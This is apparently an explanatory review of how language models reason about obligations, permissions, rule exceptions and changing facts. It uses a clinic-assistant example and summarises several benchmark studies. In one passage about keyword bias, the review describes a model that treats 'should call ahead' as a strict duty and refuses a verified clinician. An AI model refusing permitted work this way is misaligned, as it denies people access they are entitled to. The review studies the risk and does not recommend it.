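In October 2025 Ozeki and colleagues, most of them at Keio University in Tokyo, published the closest thing to a direct test of these inferences. Their deontic task has 11 patterns with a single premise, spread over 360 valid and 280 invalid problems. Eight patterns concern how "must", "may" and "not" relate. The other three concern "or":

- free choice, from "may A or B" to "may A"
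- from "may A" to "may A or B"
- Ross's pattern, from "must A" to "must A or B".

The researchers tested five models with three kinds of prompt: instructions alone, instructions with a solved example of each pattern, and a request to reason step by step.

| Model | Instructions only | With examples | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.2% | 97.0% | 85.3% |
| Phi-4 | 82.5% | 80.9% | 78.6% |
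| GPT-4o-mini | 81.4% | 87.2% | 80.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 78.8% | 94.1% | 80.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.3% | 73.3% | 73.3% |

These scores measure agreement with an answer key that departs from standard deontic logic on the three "or" patterns. There the key follows ordinary intuition, accepting free choice and rejecting the other two, which is the reverse of the standard logic's answers. Those patterns account for 160 of the 640 problems, so a program that implemented standard deontic logic perfectly would score 75%, below four of the five models.

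This also affects how to interpret GPT-4o's improvement from 84.2% to 97.0%. In the results for individual patterns, 56 of its 82 additional correct answers came from the "or" problems, where the examples included the intended answer to Ross's letter puzzle. Much of the gain may therefore come from the model learning the researchers' intended convention, not from better reasoning. Ozeki and colleagues warn that examples may encourage superficial pattern matching.

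When given only instructions, GPT-4o accepted the inference from "must A" to "may A" in 57% of problems. It accepted the equivalent inference from "not permitted" to "not obligatory" every time. Some of the failures probably came from the phrase "can choose to", which GPT-4o took to mean "optional" in its written reasoning on one problem. But this was one of five phrases used for permission, so it would have to be heavily over-represented to explain all the failures.

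A more general explanation is that the model treats "may" as "may, but need not" and "may not" as "is forbidden". Both readings are natural in English, and together they would produce this pattern of answers. They would still be a problem in an assistant, which should not conclude that it lacks permission to do what its instructions require. Formal systems also differ on whether obligation implies permission. The inference holds for static permission, but not for strong permission in Governatori and colleagues' logic, where only an explicit permissive norm can produce a strong permission.

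GPT-4o had similar trouble inferring "obliged not to" from "not permitted". It accepted the inference in 72% of problems when given only instructions, but in just 32% when it reasoned step by step. The inference is valid in standard deontic logic, but AOPL omits it by design.

A separate task had 480 problems with two premises each. Some tested denying the antecedent, an invalid inference: if Mia is a first-year student, she must submit assignments; she is not a first-year student; so she is not required to submit them. GPT-4o scored 78.3% on the whole task with instructions only and 92.3% with examples. Ozeki and colleagues report that the models did worse on patterns containing negation, particularly denying the antecedent. In a similar problem about needing a licence to drive, both Llama models accepted the invalid conclusion even after seeing examples.

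The answer key is right that some other rule might require Mia to submit assignments. But if the stated rule is the only one, nothing requires her to, so she is weakly permitted not to. When a model accepts the conclusion, the test can't show whether it reasoned badly or treated the stated rules as complete. The test also doesn't directly cover the clinic argument, because its rules impose duties, while the clinic's r2 grants a permission.

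Ozeki and colleagues wrote some problems that agreed with common sense, some that contradicted it ("It is not obligatory to care for your children") and some with made-up words. On the deontic task with instructions only, GPT-4o scored 94.0% on common-sense content, 72.3% on contradictory content and 87.3% on made-up words. In the detailed results, Phi-4 also scored higher on common-sense content (88%) than on contradictory content (76%). The paper describes Phi-4 as an exception that did best on contradictory content, but two columns in its summary seem to be swapped. All five models therefore did best when the content was plausible. This is a concern for any clinic with unusual rules. Rule r3 withholds a record even from the doctor treating the patient, and a model that relies on its general knowledge of medical practice might not apply it.

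### Sensitivity to the word "must"

The wording of a rule can also affect how models classify it. In *Deontological Keyword Bias*, Park, Lee and Choi (2025) asked models whether 445 everyday sentences that describe no real obligation were "deontic". They then added "must", "ought to", "should" or "have to" to the sentences and repeated the question. GPT-4o answered yes for 2% of the original sentences and 98% of the altered ones. Negated forms such as "must not" had about the same effect.

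People respond to these words too, but less strongly. On a scale from 0 (no obligation) to 5 (clear obligation), adding the words raised human ratings of everyday sentences from 1.90 to 3.33 and GPT-4o's from 0.10 to 4.90.

Part of this effect may come from the wording of the question. "Deontic" is a technical term, and a sentence containing "must" is deontic in one valid sense. When Park and colleagues asked instead whether a sentence mandates compliance in all cases, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini said yes to almost none of the everyday sentences, with or without the added words. Some other models still showed the effect. Four solved examples and a request for reasoning also helped, reducing the average rate of yes answers on the altered sentences from 88% to 28% across six models.

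The researchers then wrote 110 scenarios in which someone cannot fulfil an obligation, and asked whether the person must still comply. The keywords made no consistent difference to the answers. A model may therefore label a sentence as an obligation without using that label to decide a harder case. For the clinic, the risk lies in sentences such as "Clinicians should call ahead where possible". A model that took this as a strict duty might refuse a clinician who had not called, although r2 contains no such condition. Park and colleagues did not test that kind of decision, or permission words such as "may".

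### Evidence from newer models

All the models in these two studies are old by the standards of 2026, and there appears to be no published rerun of Ozeki and colleagues' patterns on a model released this year. The nearest follow-up, from the same group, is *Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models*. In it, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-32B, which reason before they answer, scored 100% and 98.8% without examples at choosing which cases to check for violations. Its 80 problems covered obligations and prohibitions, and the group left permission to future work. The scores suggest that newer models have overcome some of the earlier difficulty with conditional rules and negation, but they are little evidence of how models handle permission.

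More reasoning could even move models away from what people mean by a permission. *Entertain, then Cancel* (Kou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) varied how long models think before they interpret a sentence. In ordinary speech, "A or B" often suggests "not both", although logic allows both. GPT-5 drew that inference 18.8 percentage points less often at high reasoning effort than at minimal effort. In 30 of 40 open models, thinking also weakened the everyday reading of "or", of "some", or of both. But in the main test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 moved towards the everyday reading of "some", and its smaller shift on "or" was statistically unclear.

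Free choice also goes beyond the literal meaning of "or". If longer thinking makes models read it more literally too, a model told that it may send a record by post or by fax could come to doubt that it may use the fax. This is a guess, because Kou and colleagues tested "not both" rather than free choice. Longer thinking might instead help with the step from "must" to "may", where a more literal reading would make the valid answer easier to accept.

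## Exceptions and priorities between rules

At turn 3, r2 permits sharing while r1 and r3 forbid it. The simple input/output operation can't handle this conflict, so the clinic needs a logic that lets one rule make an exception to another without a contradiction.

Reasoning of this kind is *defeasible*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* applies the term to arguments that are rationally compelling but not deductively valid, so their conclusions can be false even when their premises are true. At turn 2 it is reasonable to conclude that the assistant may share the record. That conclusion no longer holds once the patient objects at turn 3, but the objection doesn't show that the earlier reasoning was bad.

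Donald Nute introduced defeasible logic in 1994. According to *Defeasible Reasoning*, a documentation page for the rule-programming system Flora-2, many versions have followed, with subtle differences in how their proofs work. The 2012 version by Governatori and colleagues adds obligation and permission, which makes it a *defeasible deontic logic*.

### Rules that can lose

A theory in this logic has a set of facts, a set of rules and a *superiority relation*, written >, which says which of two conflicting rules wins. There are three kinds of rule:

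- A *strict rule*, written →, has no exceptions.
- A *defeasible rule*, written ⇒, gives its conclusion unless a contrary rule blocks or outranks it.
- A *defeater*, written ⇝, can block a conclusion but doesn't give one.

Neufeld (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, uses all three kinds of rule to represent a traffic law. Drivers must not proceed at a red light (a defeasible rule), but they may turn right if it is safe (a defeater). A strict rule adds that turning right counts as proceeding. Without this strict rule, a program would have no basis for connecting the permission with the prohibition. Governatori and colleagues leave strict rules out of their formal system for simplicity, and the clinic example doesn't need them.

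In their notation, ⇒ₒ introduces an obligation and ⇒ₚ a permission. The clinic's rules become:

- r1: ⇒ₒ ¬s
- r2: v ⇒ₚ s
- r3: v, n ⇒ₒ ¬s
- r4: e ⇒ₚ s

The ranking is r2 > r1, r3 > r2, r4 > r1 and r4 > r3. r1 has no condition before its arrow, so it always applies.

### The proof procedure

To prove that sharing is permitted:

1. Find a permissive rule for sharing that applies, meaning that all its conditions are in the fact base.
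2. List every applicable rule that makes it obligatory not to share.
3. For each rule on that list, find an applicable rule in favour of sharing that outranks it.

If step 3 succeeds for the whole list, sharing is permitted. Permissions not to share don't go on the list, because someone can be permitted both to share and not to share.

The proof that sharing is forbidden has the same three steps with the sides swapped, but the list of opposing rules is longer because it includes obligations to share, permissions to share and defeaters. Only an obligation not to share can overcome a permission or a defeater. Both procedures also accept a verdict supplied as a fact, such as a court order not to release a record.

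A condition that is missing from the fact base counts as unsatisfied, even if nobody has checked it. If no one has recorded the patient's objection, r3 doesn't apply.

### An objection, then an emergency

At turn 3 the facts are v and n. The proof that sharing is forbidden goes as follows:

1. r3 forbids sharing, and both its conditions hold.
2. On the other side, r2 applies because the clinician is verified. r4 doesn't apply, because there is no emergency.
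3. r3 outranks r2.

So O ¬s holds. An attempt to prove the permission fails. r2 applies and outranks r1, but no applicable rule outranks r3.

At turn 4 an emergency has begun, so the facts are v, n and e. Now the proof of the permission succeeds:

1. r4 permits sharing, and its condition holds.
2. r1 and r3 both apply and forbid it.
3. r4 outranks both.

So P s holds. The prohibition is no longer provable, because neither r1 nor r3 outranks r4. Governatori and colleagues prove that the permission and the prohibition cannot both hold if the supplied facts are consistent and the ranking has no cycles.

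The rule that wins in step 3 can differ from the one in step 1. Suppose the clinic had forgotten to rank r4 above r1. At turn 4, r2 would still outrank r1 and r4 would still outrank r3, so together they would establish the permission, though neither could alone. The missing ranking would matter only when an unverified person asked during an emergency, so tests that always use a verified clinician would miss it. In that case, r1 and r4 would apply with no ranking between them, and the logic would give no verdict.

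### When a priority is missing

Under this procedure, sharing at turn 4 is only weakly permitted if r3 and r4 have no ranking, because the proof of the permission fails at r3, which no rule outranks, and the proof of the prohibition fails at r4.

Governatori and colleagues give the example of a park where one rule bans vehicles and another requires them to enter in an emergency. Unless one rule is ranked above the other, entering and staying out are both weakly permitted, so an ambulance driver can't tell from the rules which to do.

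Giving out the clinic's opening hours produces the same pair of failed proofs. A program that reports only verdicts can't distinguish an act that no rule covers from one on which two rules conflict. It would also have to keep the list of undefeated rules for someone at the clinic to see that r3 and r4 need a ranking.

### Permissive rules and defeaters

The clinic could also write r2 as a defeater, v ⇝ s. At turn 2, the defeater would block r1 because no applicable obligation outranks r2. But a defeater supports no conclusion of its own, so sharing would be weakly permitted, whereas the permissive rule makes it strongly permitted.

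As in the Italian tax law, this matters if another rule depends on the permission. Suppose the clinic adds a rule that an assistant permitted to share a record may also share the attached scans. In this logic, that rule applies only if P s is derived.

Governatori and colleagues also offer alternative definitions under which a defeater does support a strong permission. Defeaters and permissive rules then behave almost identically, differing mainly in that a permissive rule can list several permissions in order of preference. A clinic's rule might permit sending records through its secure portal or, failing that, by post. The rule would then permit post only if permission to use the portal could not be derived, for example because another rule forbade the portal.

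Writing an exception as an obligation is a worse mistake. Governatori and colleagues imagine a ban on U-turns at traffic lights, with an exception where a sign says "U-turn permitted". If the exception is written as an obligation and overrides the ban, every driver who reaches the sign has to make a U-turn.

### The cost of checking at every turn

Governatori and colleagues prove that a program can compute all the verdicts of a theory in linear time, meaning the time grows in proportion to the theory's size. They measure size by counting the rules and every occurrence of a fact or act. The clinic's four rules contain eight such occurrences, so the theory's size is 12 before the facts are added.

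The program strikes out conditions that the facts satisfy and deletes rules whose conditions fail, then uses each verdict it reaches in the same way. This leaves less to process after each deletion and avoids a separate search for each proof. At turn 4 it strikes v from r2, v and n from r3, and e from r4, which leaves four rules without conditions and a ranking to look up. The size measure excludes the ranking, which could have an entry for every pair of rules.

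This takes little enough computation to repeat from scratch at every turn for a set of rules that would fit in a system prompt. Neufeld does something similar with a version of Pac-Man in which the player must not eat ghosts. For each state of the game, a program builds a new theory from the norms and the current facts, and a theorem prover checks whether the chosen action is forbidden. If it is, the learning agent receives a punishment. The facts of a game are easy to label, though. In the clinic, a person or a program would first have to establish that "I'd rather you didn't send that" is an objection, and the linear-time result doesn't cover that step.

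Other logics of exceptions require more computation. *An Update Semantics for Defeasible Obligations* (van der Torre and Tan, 1999) presents one that checks every order in which someone could have issued the premises, and ten premises have more than 3.6 million orders. *From Explicit Allowances to Defeasible Deontic Operators* (Ciabattoni, Dik and colleagues) shows that checking validity in its logic of permissions is PSPACE-complete, and computer scientists expect such problems to take exponential time in the worst case. Checking validity is a harder task than computing the verdicts of one fixed theory, so the comparison with linear time is only rough.

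### Where formal systems disagree

In the 2012 logic, r3 overrides r2 only because the clinic ranks it higher, not because r3 covers a narrower case. In van der Torre and Tan's logic, the more specific obligation takes priority automatically. For example, one regulation forbids a fence around a cottage, and another requires a fence if the cottage is next to a cliff. Nobody has to rank the two regulations, because the logic treats cottages next to cliffs as exceptional.

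Their paper covers only obligations, but the principle is easy to apply to the clinic. r1 has no condition, r2 requires a verified clinician, and r3 requires both that and an objection. Specificity alone would put r2 above r1, r3 above r2 and r4 above r1. Turn 4 depends on the order of r3 and r4, which specificity couldn't determine because an emergency and an objection can each occur without the other. Specificity can also give the wrong order, as when a regulator's blanket ban is meant to prevail over a clinic's narrower permission.

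Van der Torre and Tan also have to separate exceptions from violations. Suppose a third regulation requires any fence to be white, and a cottage nowhere near a cliff has a white fence. They count this as a violation of the first regulation, because the third regulates the colour of fences but doesn't permit them. In general, they treat a breach as a violation unless a more specific obligation overrides the rule, so that offenders have little chance to excuse themselves as exceptional cases.

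Ciabattoni and colleagues also handle exceptions without a ranking, by comparing possible situations according to which explicit permissions each satisfies. Their test case is a rule against eating with your fingers, with an exception for asparagus. Some earlier logics imply that you shouldn't eat asparagus, while others cancel the general rule. Their logic keeps both the rule and the exception without banning asparagus. They see no obvious connection between their logic and defeasible deontic logic.

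Defeasible logics also differ in how they handle disputed facts. Suppose an opt-out form normally means that a patient objects, a consent form normally means that they don't, and the clinic has both forms for the same patient, with no rule about which prevails. A verified clinician asks for the record. In standard defeasible logic, the objection is unproved, so r3 doesn't apply and r2 permits sharing. Logicians call this *ambiguity blocking*, because the uncertainty about the objection doesn't carry over to the conclusion about sharing. In a logic with *ambiguity propagation*, the possible objection still counts against sharing, so neither permission nor prohibition follows, which looks safer for medical records.

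Finally, systems differ in how much of each argument they compare. Suppose a default says that anyone writing from a hospital address is normally a verified clinician, and the clinic ranks this default below r1. The argument for sharing uses the default and then r2, while the argument against sharing uses only r1. A *last-link* comparison looks only at the final rules, and r2 outranks r1, so the assistant may share. A *weakest-link* comparison looks at all the rules in each argument. On its "elitist" version, an argument loses if one of its rules is weaker than every rule on the other side. The default is weaker than r1, so the argument for sharing loses. On the "democratic" version, an argument loses only if every one of its rules is weaker than some rule on the other side. Because r2 is not weaker than r1, the assistant may share.

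A test question about conflicting rules therefore often has no correct answer unless the test includes a method for resolving them. If a model lets r3 override r2 without a stated ranking, its answer is correct under van der Torre and Tan's principle but wrong under the 2012 logic.

### GPT-4o on defeasible-logic tests

Tachmazidis, Batsakis and Antoniou (2024), in *Benchmarking Defeasible Reasoning with Large Language Models*, adapted tests for defeasible-logic programs. They turned each rule into a sentence about an invented species, such as "If A0000002 is an Arkon, then typically A0000001 is an Arkon", and asked GPT-4o to reason step by step about whether A0000000 was an Arkon. They used eight sets of rules, each in four variants, with the sentences in logical or random order.

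GPT-4o got 25 of the 32 right. It made no mistakes on simple chains or circles of rules, or on a set in which a stated priority settled every conflict. It failed all four variants of a set with stacked conflicts and no priorities, and two variants of a similar set with only some priorities. The remaining error came from replacing one item's name with another.

Tachmazidis and colleagues conclude that the model resolved conflicts when given a priority between rules, but did not allow for cases where neither a claim nor its negation follows. In this pilot study, GPT-4o answered each variant only once, and all four variants of a set shared a conversation, so earlier answers may have influenced later ones. The answer key also assumes ambiguity blocking, under which a claim left disputed at one level counts as unproved at the next. In the basic version of the stacked set, this allows a definite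 conclusion about A0000000, whereas a logic that propagates ambiguity would leave that claim undecided.

### Birds, penguins and Quakers

Kirkpatrick and Sterken (2025), in *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested 28 models on 20 patterns of default reasoning. The premises were *generics*, sentences such as "birds fly" that tolerate exceptions. Two of the patterns correspond closely to the clinic's problems:

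- In the *Penguin Principle*, birds fly, penguins are birds that don't fly, and Tweety is a penguin. The expected answer is that Tweety doesn't fly, so specificity wins without a stated ranking.
- In the *Nixon Diamond*, Quakers are pacifists, Republicans are not, and Nixon is both. The expected answer is that nothing follows about whether Nixon is a pacifist, as when r3 and r4 have no ranking.

The main score covers 15 patterns whose answers are uncontroversial among experts. Models answered yes or no, either immediately or after step-by-step reasoning. Guessing would score 50%.

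| Model | Immediate answer | Change with step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 96.5% | −7.6 points |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 96.0% | −0.3 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 93.5% | −12.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 87.9% | −18.8 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 78.2% | +17.4 |
| Llama 2 Chat 70B | 78.1% | −41.5 |

Reasoning lowered accuracy by an average of 11 percentage points among models that scored above 75% without it. Kirkpatrick and Sterken read the wrong answers of three models and found four common errors: treating a generic as a rule without exceptions, requiring deductive proof, rejecting a generic because the statistics might not support it, and reasoning sensibly but then giving the opposite answer. On the Nixon Diamond, Claude models scored above 80%, while scores in the GPT-4 family ranged from below chance to perfect.

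A control question makes the high scores less impressive. Given a generic and one instance of it, such as "dogs have a tail" and "David is a dog", the models correctly accepted the default conclusion 81% of the time on average. But when asked whether the conclusion followed *deductively*, they correctly said no only 25% of the time. Many of them may have been treating "dogs have a tail" as "all dogs have a tail", or leaning towards yes. Either tendency gives the right answer until there is an exception. In the clinic example, a model that read r2 as "verified clinicians may always see records" would be correct at turn 2 and wrong at turn 3.

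### New information that should change nothing

*Evaluating Defeasible Reasoning in LLMs with DEFREASING* (Allaway and McKeown, 2025) tests whether models can judge how new information affects a default conclusion. The dataset has about 95,000 questions built from roughly 8,000 generics, such as "cats sleep in trees." In one example, a Wumox, an invented animal, is a cat, so Wumoxes presumably sleep in trees. The model then gets another fact and has to say whether it strengthens the conclusion, weakens it or has no effect. The fact that cheetahs are cats that don't sleep in trees should weaken the conclusion, while the fact that dogs don't sleep in trees should have no effect.

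None of the 12 models did well on all five patterns. The best model's F1 score, which penalises both missed and false answers, was about 0.64 out of 1. The models were generally better at recognising support than exceptions, and they struggled to dismiss irrelevant facts. Allaway and McKeown found that poor results often came from relying on world knowledge instead of the premises.

These questions are about how strongly to believe something, not whether a rule applies. If a Wumox is not a cheetah, the fact about cheetahs triggers no rule about Wumoxes, so a defeasible logic would keep the same verdict. Likewise, one patient's objection shouldn't make the clinic's assistant hesitate over another patient's record. The trouble with irrelevant facts is therefore more worrying for the clinic than the trouble with weakening evidence.

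### A harder test from 2026

All the models in those three studies are now old. *ArgGYM* (Deveci, Tan Çalık and colleagues, September 2026) is a much harder test, and some of the models it evaluates are current. It uses ASPIC+, a framework that builds arguments from premises and rules and works out which of them survive attack. Its 1,440 problems cover 15 levels of complexity and are divided equally between last-link and weakest-link comparison. In some tasks the model has to say which claims stand. In others it must add a priority or a counterargument that produces a required result, and a program checks whether it does.

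The scores below are for five of the 18 models, each at its best reasoning setting. Only complete solutions count, and I rounded the scores to whole numbers.

| Model | All problems | Levels 1–5 | Levels 11–15 | Last-link | Weakest-link |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 45% | 58% | 35% | 51% | 39% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 39% | 59% | 26% | 50% | 29% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 39% | 50% | 29% | 51% | 27% |
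| GPT-OSS 120B | 29% | 45% | 16% | 35% | 23% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 27% | 42% | 17% | 37% | 17% |

The low totals don't mean that the models would misapply four short rules, because many of these answers were partly right and some of the tasks go well beyond what a clinic assistant has to do. The gap between the last two columns is more relevant. All five models did worse when they had to compare whole arguments. This may be because weakest-link problems take more steps, or because the models tend to compare only the final rules whatever the convention. The answer key seems reliable, since a separately written ASPIC+ program reproduced its verdicts, and scoring the audited runs with that program changed no overall result by more than 0.1 points.

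Reasoning helped on ArgGYM. Gemma 4 31B's score rose from 14% to 27% with thinking switched on, and GPT-OSS 120B's rose from 12% at low effort to 29% at high effort. The contrast with Kirkpatrick and Sterken's results may come from the kind of question. They asked what one could "defeasibly infer" from everyday sentences, and some models reasoned their way to a stricter standard. ArgGYM's problems have exact rules and take many steps, so working through them helps more.

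Deveci and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, using the checking program's verdicts as rewards. Its success rate on new problems rose from 20% to 53%, with gains extending to levels and task configurations it had not trained on. It improved on only some outside benchmarks. The study included no Claude models and none of OpenAI's GPT-6 series, so it does not show how well the strongest current systems handle conflicts between rules.

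## Permissions when the facts change

The proof procedure for defeasible rules takes a fact base and returns a verdict. When a fact changes, the system runs the procedure again on the new fact base, and the old verdict has no further force. For the clinic's six turns this gives:

| Turn | Facts that hold | Rules that apply | Deciding rule | Sharing is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | r1 | r1 | forbidden |
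| 2 | v | r1, r2 | r2 | permitted |
| 3 | v, n | r1, r2, r3 | r3 | forbidden |
| 4 | v, n, e | all four | r4 | permitted |
| 5 | v, n | r1, r2, r3 | r3 | forbidden |
| 6 | v | r1, r2 | r2 | permitted |

Nobody has to grant the permission again at turn 6, because r2 was in force all along and the clinician has been verified since turn 2. Only r3 blocked the permission, and r3 stops applying when the patient withdraws the objection.

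Likewise, the permission at turn 4 does not carry over to turn 5. If the assistant wrote "I can share this record" during the emergency, that sentence is still in the conversation at turn 5, but it has no effect under the rules. A release made at turn 4 remains a permitted release after the emergency ends, because whether an act is permitted depends on the facts at the time of the act.

A weakness of this timeline as a test is that the verdict flips at every event, so an assistant could get all six turns right without understanding the rules, by reversing its last answer each time. A better test would include events that change a fact but not the verdict. For example, if the patient withdraws the objection during the emergency, both r2 and r4 permit sharing, and r2 still permits it after the emergency ends. An assistant that stops permitting sharing when the emergency ends would get this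 wrong.

### Facts that last until something ends them

The clinic verifies the clinician at turn 2, and nobody mentions it again. For r2 to apply at turn 6, something has to carry v forward. The *event calculus*, which Robert Kowalski and Marek Sergot introduced in 1986, does this by working out what is true at a given time from a list of events and their effects. Shanahan, in *The Event Calculus Explained*, calls anything that can change over time a *fluent*, and gives this as one of the central axioms:

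HoldsAt(f, t₂) ← Happens(a, t₁) ∧ Initiates(a, f, t₁) ∧ t₁ < t₂ ∧ ¬Clipped(t₁, f, t₂)

Here ← means "if" and ∧ means "and". The fluent f holds at time t₂ if some earlier event a started it and no event since has ended, or "clipped", it. In the clinic, verification starts v, the patient's objection starts n and the withdrawal ends n. No event in the timeline ends v, so v still holds at turn 6.

The axioms also specify that a fluent doesn't yet hold at the exact moment of the event that starts it, but still holds at the moment of the event that ends it. A written policy would probably leave this detail out. If a release and an objection have the same timestamp, the release counts as coming first, and r3 doesn't forbid it.

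The axiom is not enough, because it doesn't rule out unexpected effects. In Shanahan's example, someone loads a gun, sneezes and then shoots. Unless the theory includes a statement that sneezing doesn't unload a gun, it doesn't imply that the victim dies. Listing everything that each event leaves unchanged would be hopeless, and the *frame problem* is how to avoid having to. Shanahan solves it with two default assumptions: events have only their stated effects, and only the stated events occur. The clinician's question about opening hours therefore doesn't affect the verification, and neither does the suspension of the clinician's medical licence if nobody tells the system about it.

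Someone who uses the event calculus has to write down in advance what each event starts and ends. A conversation resembles a list of events but doesn't include these statements, so a language model has to work out from the wording, and from what it knows about clinics, that "fine, go ahead and send it" ends an objection.

Some systems treat the norms themselves as fluents. *Obligation-Producing Actions* (2026) represents contractual obligations this way in the situation calculus, a related logic. The obligations all start out false, and actions make them true. *Knowledge Representation Concepts for Automated SLA Management*, a paper on service contracts, builds obligations, permissions and prohibitions into the event calculus because standard deontic logic doesn't describe how events affect norms.

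This suits a contract in which a delivery creates a duty to pay, but it would be awkward for the clinic. If the permission to share were a fluent, the objection would have to end it, and withdrawing the objection would have to restart it only if the clinician was still verified. Deriving the permission from the facts each time avoids writing such rules for every combination of events.

### Deadlines and silence

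Persistence can be dangerous. If staff report an emergency at 9 a.m. and nobody reports its end, e holds all day and r4 keeps permitting releases. The clinic could have an emergency expire after two hours, but then the passing of time has to count as an event.

In *A Framework for Automatic Monitoring of Norms that regulate Time Constrained Actions* (2021), the program follows a separate branch of the norm if an obligation's deadline passes before the required action happens. *Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents (Full Edition)* (2017) gives obligations and prohibitions a compliance period. A triggering action starts the norm, which then holds as a fluent (a fact that can change over time). An obligation ends when the agent fulfils it, and an agent complies with a prohibition by reaching the end of the period without breaking it. An expiring permission is simpler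 because leaving it unused doesn't violate it, but tracking it still requires a clock. A language model can tell the time only if software supplies it, for instance as a timestamp on each message.

The system also needs a policy for facts that nobody has mentioned. Defeasible logic and the 2021 framework both treat them as not holding, a convention that programmers call *negation as failure*. This is cautious when the unmentioned fact is a verification but risky when it is an objection, because r2 then permits sharing even if nobody has asked the patient whether they object.

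Shanahan's fuller version of the event calculus can also record that a fluent does *not* hold, which lets a system distinguish "no objection" from "nobody knows". It can also suspend persistence, so that after someone spins the chamber of a loaded revolver, neither "loaded" nor "not loaded" follows. A clinic might want to suspend the persistence of v in the same way after a report that someone has stolen a clinician's password. It would then need a rule for requests from people whose status is unknown, which r1 to r4 don't provide.

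### Correcting a mistake or recording a change

Suppose a database records that Bob has a book, and someone changes the entry to John. Kowalski (1992), in *Database Updates in the Event Calculus*, points out that Bob may have given John the book, or John may have had it from the beginning and the database was wrong. Logicians call recording a change in the world an *update* and correcting a false belief a *revision*. An ordinary database stores only the current state, so both look the same.

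The difference matters for a permission that someone has already used. Suppose the assistant shares a record with a verified clinician on Monday, and on Tuesday the clinic removes v from the fact base. Sharing is now forbidden, whatever the reason for the removal. But if a regulator suspended the clinician's licence on Tuesday morning, Monday's release was permitted. If the clinic instead discovered that it had verified an impostor, the release was never permitted, and the clinic must send the patient a breach notice. A program with access only to the present fact base can't distinguish these cases.

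Kowalski describes databases that keep start and end times for each fact. Some record two sets of times, one for when the fact held in the world and one for when the database contained it. With both, an auditor could show that the release to the impostor was wrongful and that the assistant had followed its rules given the information it had.

### Withdrawing the support for an answer

Park, Lim and Choi (2026) looked for the error described earlier, in which a model drops a conclusion because one of the reasons for it has been withdrawn, in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* Their simplest task, SimplePriority, lists three candidates with scores and gives one of them priority. The model must choose the candidate with priority or, if nobody has it, the one with the highest score. After the model answers, the next message withdraws the priority statement and repeats the question.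 In half the cases, the candidate who had priority also has the highest score, so the answer should stay the same.

Park and colleagues adapted three existing datasets in the same way. In bAbI, a model must work out where a person is after a series of movements, while in FOLIO and ProofWriter it must decide whether a statement follows from some premises. Park and colleagues tested ten open-weight models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, which answered either directly or after writing a brief reason. The figures are average accuracies.

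| Task | First answer | Should stay: direct | Should stay: with reason | Should change: direct | Should change: with reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimplePriority | 100.0% | 46.7% | 74.5% | 93.1% | 91.8% |
| bAbI | 76.1% | 64.5% | 79.8% | 56.4% | 80.1% |
| FOLIO | 63.1% | 30.9% | 53.5% | 81.3% | 80.9% |
| ProofWriter | 52.7% | 28.6% | 41.2% | 42.3% | 58.4% |

Scores on SimplePriority vary widely around the average. When the answer should have stayed the same and the models gave no reason, Qwen3-32B got 97.8% right, Qwen3-14B 17.1% and OLMo-3-7B 0.2%. Guessing among three candidates would give about 33%, so the low scorers were systematically moving away from the right answer. Some of the written reasons show how this happened. Gemma-3-27B, for example, correctly stated that the highest score now decided the matter, but chose a candidate with 774 points over the former priority holder,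 who had 837. It treated the former priority holder as withdrawn, when only their priority had been withdrawn. Giving a reason raised Qwen3-14B's score to 97.5%, but Mistral-7B's only from 5.4% to 9.0%.

The FOLIO and ProofWriter results need more caution. The models often got the first answer wrong, so some later errors have nothing to do with the withdrawal. Whenever the answer should change, the new answer is always "Unknown", so a model that said "Unknown" after every withdrawal would score 100% on those cases and zero on the others. FOLIO's direct scores suggest a lean toward "Unknown", since accuracy is higher on the changed answers than on the first answers. FOLIO's 500 test cases are also variations on only 24 originals.

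Telling five of the models to judge from the remaining evidence raised their direct accuracy on the "should stay" cases by only 3.2 percentage points on average, compared with 1.4 for general advice to be careful. Training on examples helped much more, with average gains of 31.5 to 53.2 points on new cases from the same dataset. But models trained only on SimplePriority gained only 2 to 6 points on the other three datasets. To train this error out of its assistant, a clinic would probably need examples much like its own cases.

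### Answers that should have changed

Other studies find the opposite error. In *DeltaLogic*, Dhanda (2026) gave small models a set of premises and a question, then changed the premises slightly and asked again. Each change added or removed support for the conclusion, added a fact that defeated it, or added something irrelevant. Dhanda measured *inertia*, how often a model that was right at first kept its answer when the answer should have changed, and *over-flip*, how often it changed an answer that should have stayed the same.

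| Model | Episodes | First answer correct | Second answer correct | Inertia | Over-flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 30 | 66.7% | 46.7% | 60% | 0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 20 | 65% | 45% | 60% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 20 | 95% | 85% | 20% | 10% |

A fourth model, Qwen3-0.6B, answered "Uncertain" to every question after the change. Qwen3-1.7B was always right when the new premise supported the conclusion, and always wrong when the change removed support or added a defeating fact. In the clinic, the end of the emergency removes support for a permission and the patient's objection defeats one, so errors in these cases matter more. However, each model was tested on only 20 or 30 episodes, so a single answer changes its overall accuracy by three to five percentage points.

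Both studies tested Qwen3-4B, and the results suggest that whether it changes its answers too rarely or too often depends on the task. On Dhanda's ProofWriter items, it never correctly changed an answer that had lost its support. On Park and colleagues' version of ProofWriter, it did so only 15.4% of the time when answering directly. On SimplePriority, however, it made every change it should have, along with many it shouldn't have. This may be because SimplePriority offers an obvious alternative to switch to, whereas ProofWriter requires the model to recognise that nothing follows any more.

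Models seem to make both errors when facts change repeatedly. *AGM-Bench*, named after the standard theory of belief revision that Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published in 1985, tested seven models, including o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, on 2,400 synthetic scenarios. The models usually accepted new information and stayed consistent with it. Over a series of revisions, however, they kept retracted information and dropped beliefs that the new evidence didn't affect. The two reasoning models did better than the others on a single revision but got worse faster as revisions accumulated. *Belief Revision* (Wilie, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2024) had already found that models good at updating often did worse when no update was necessary.

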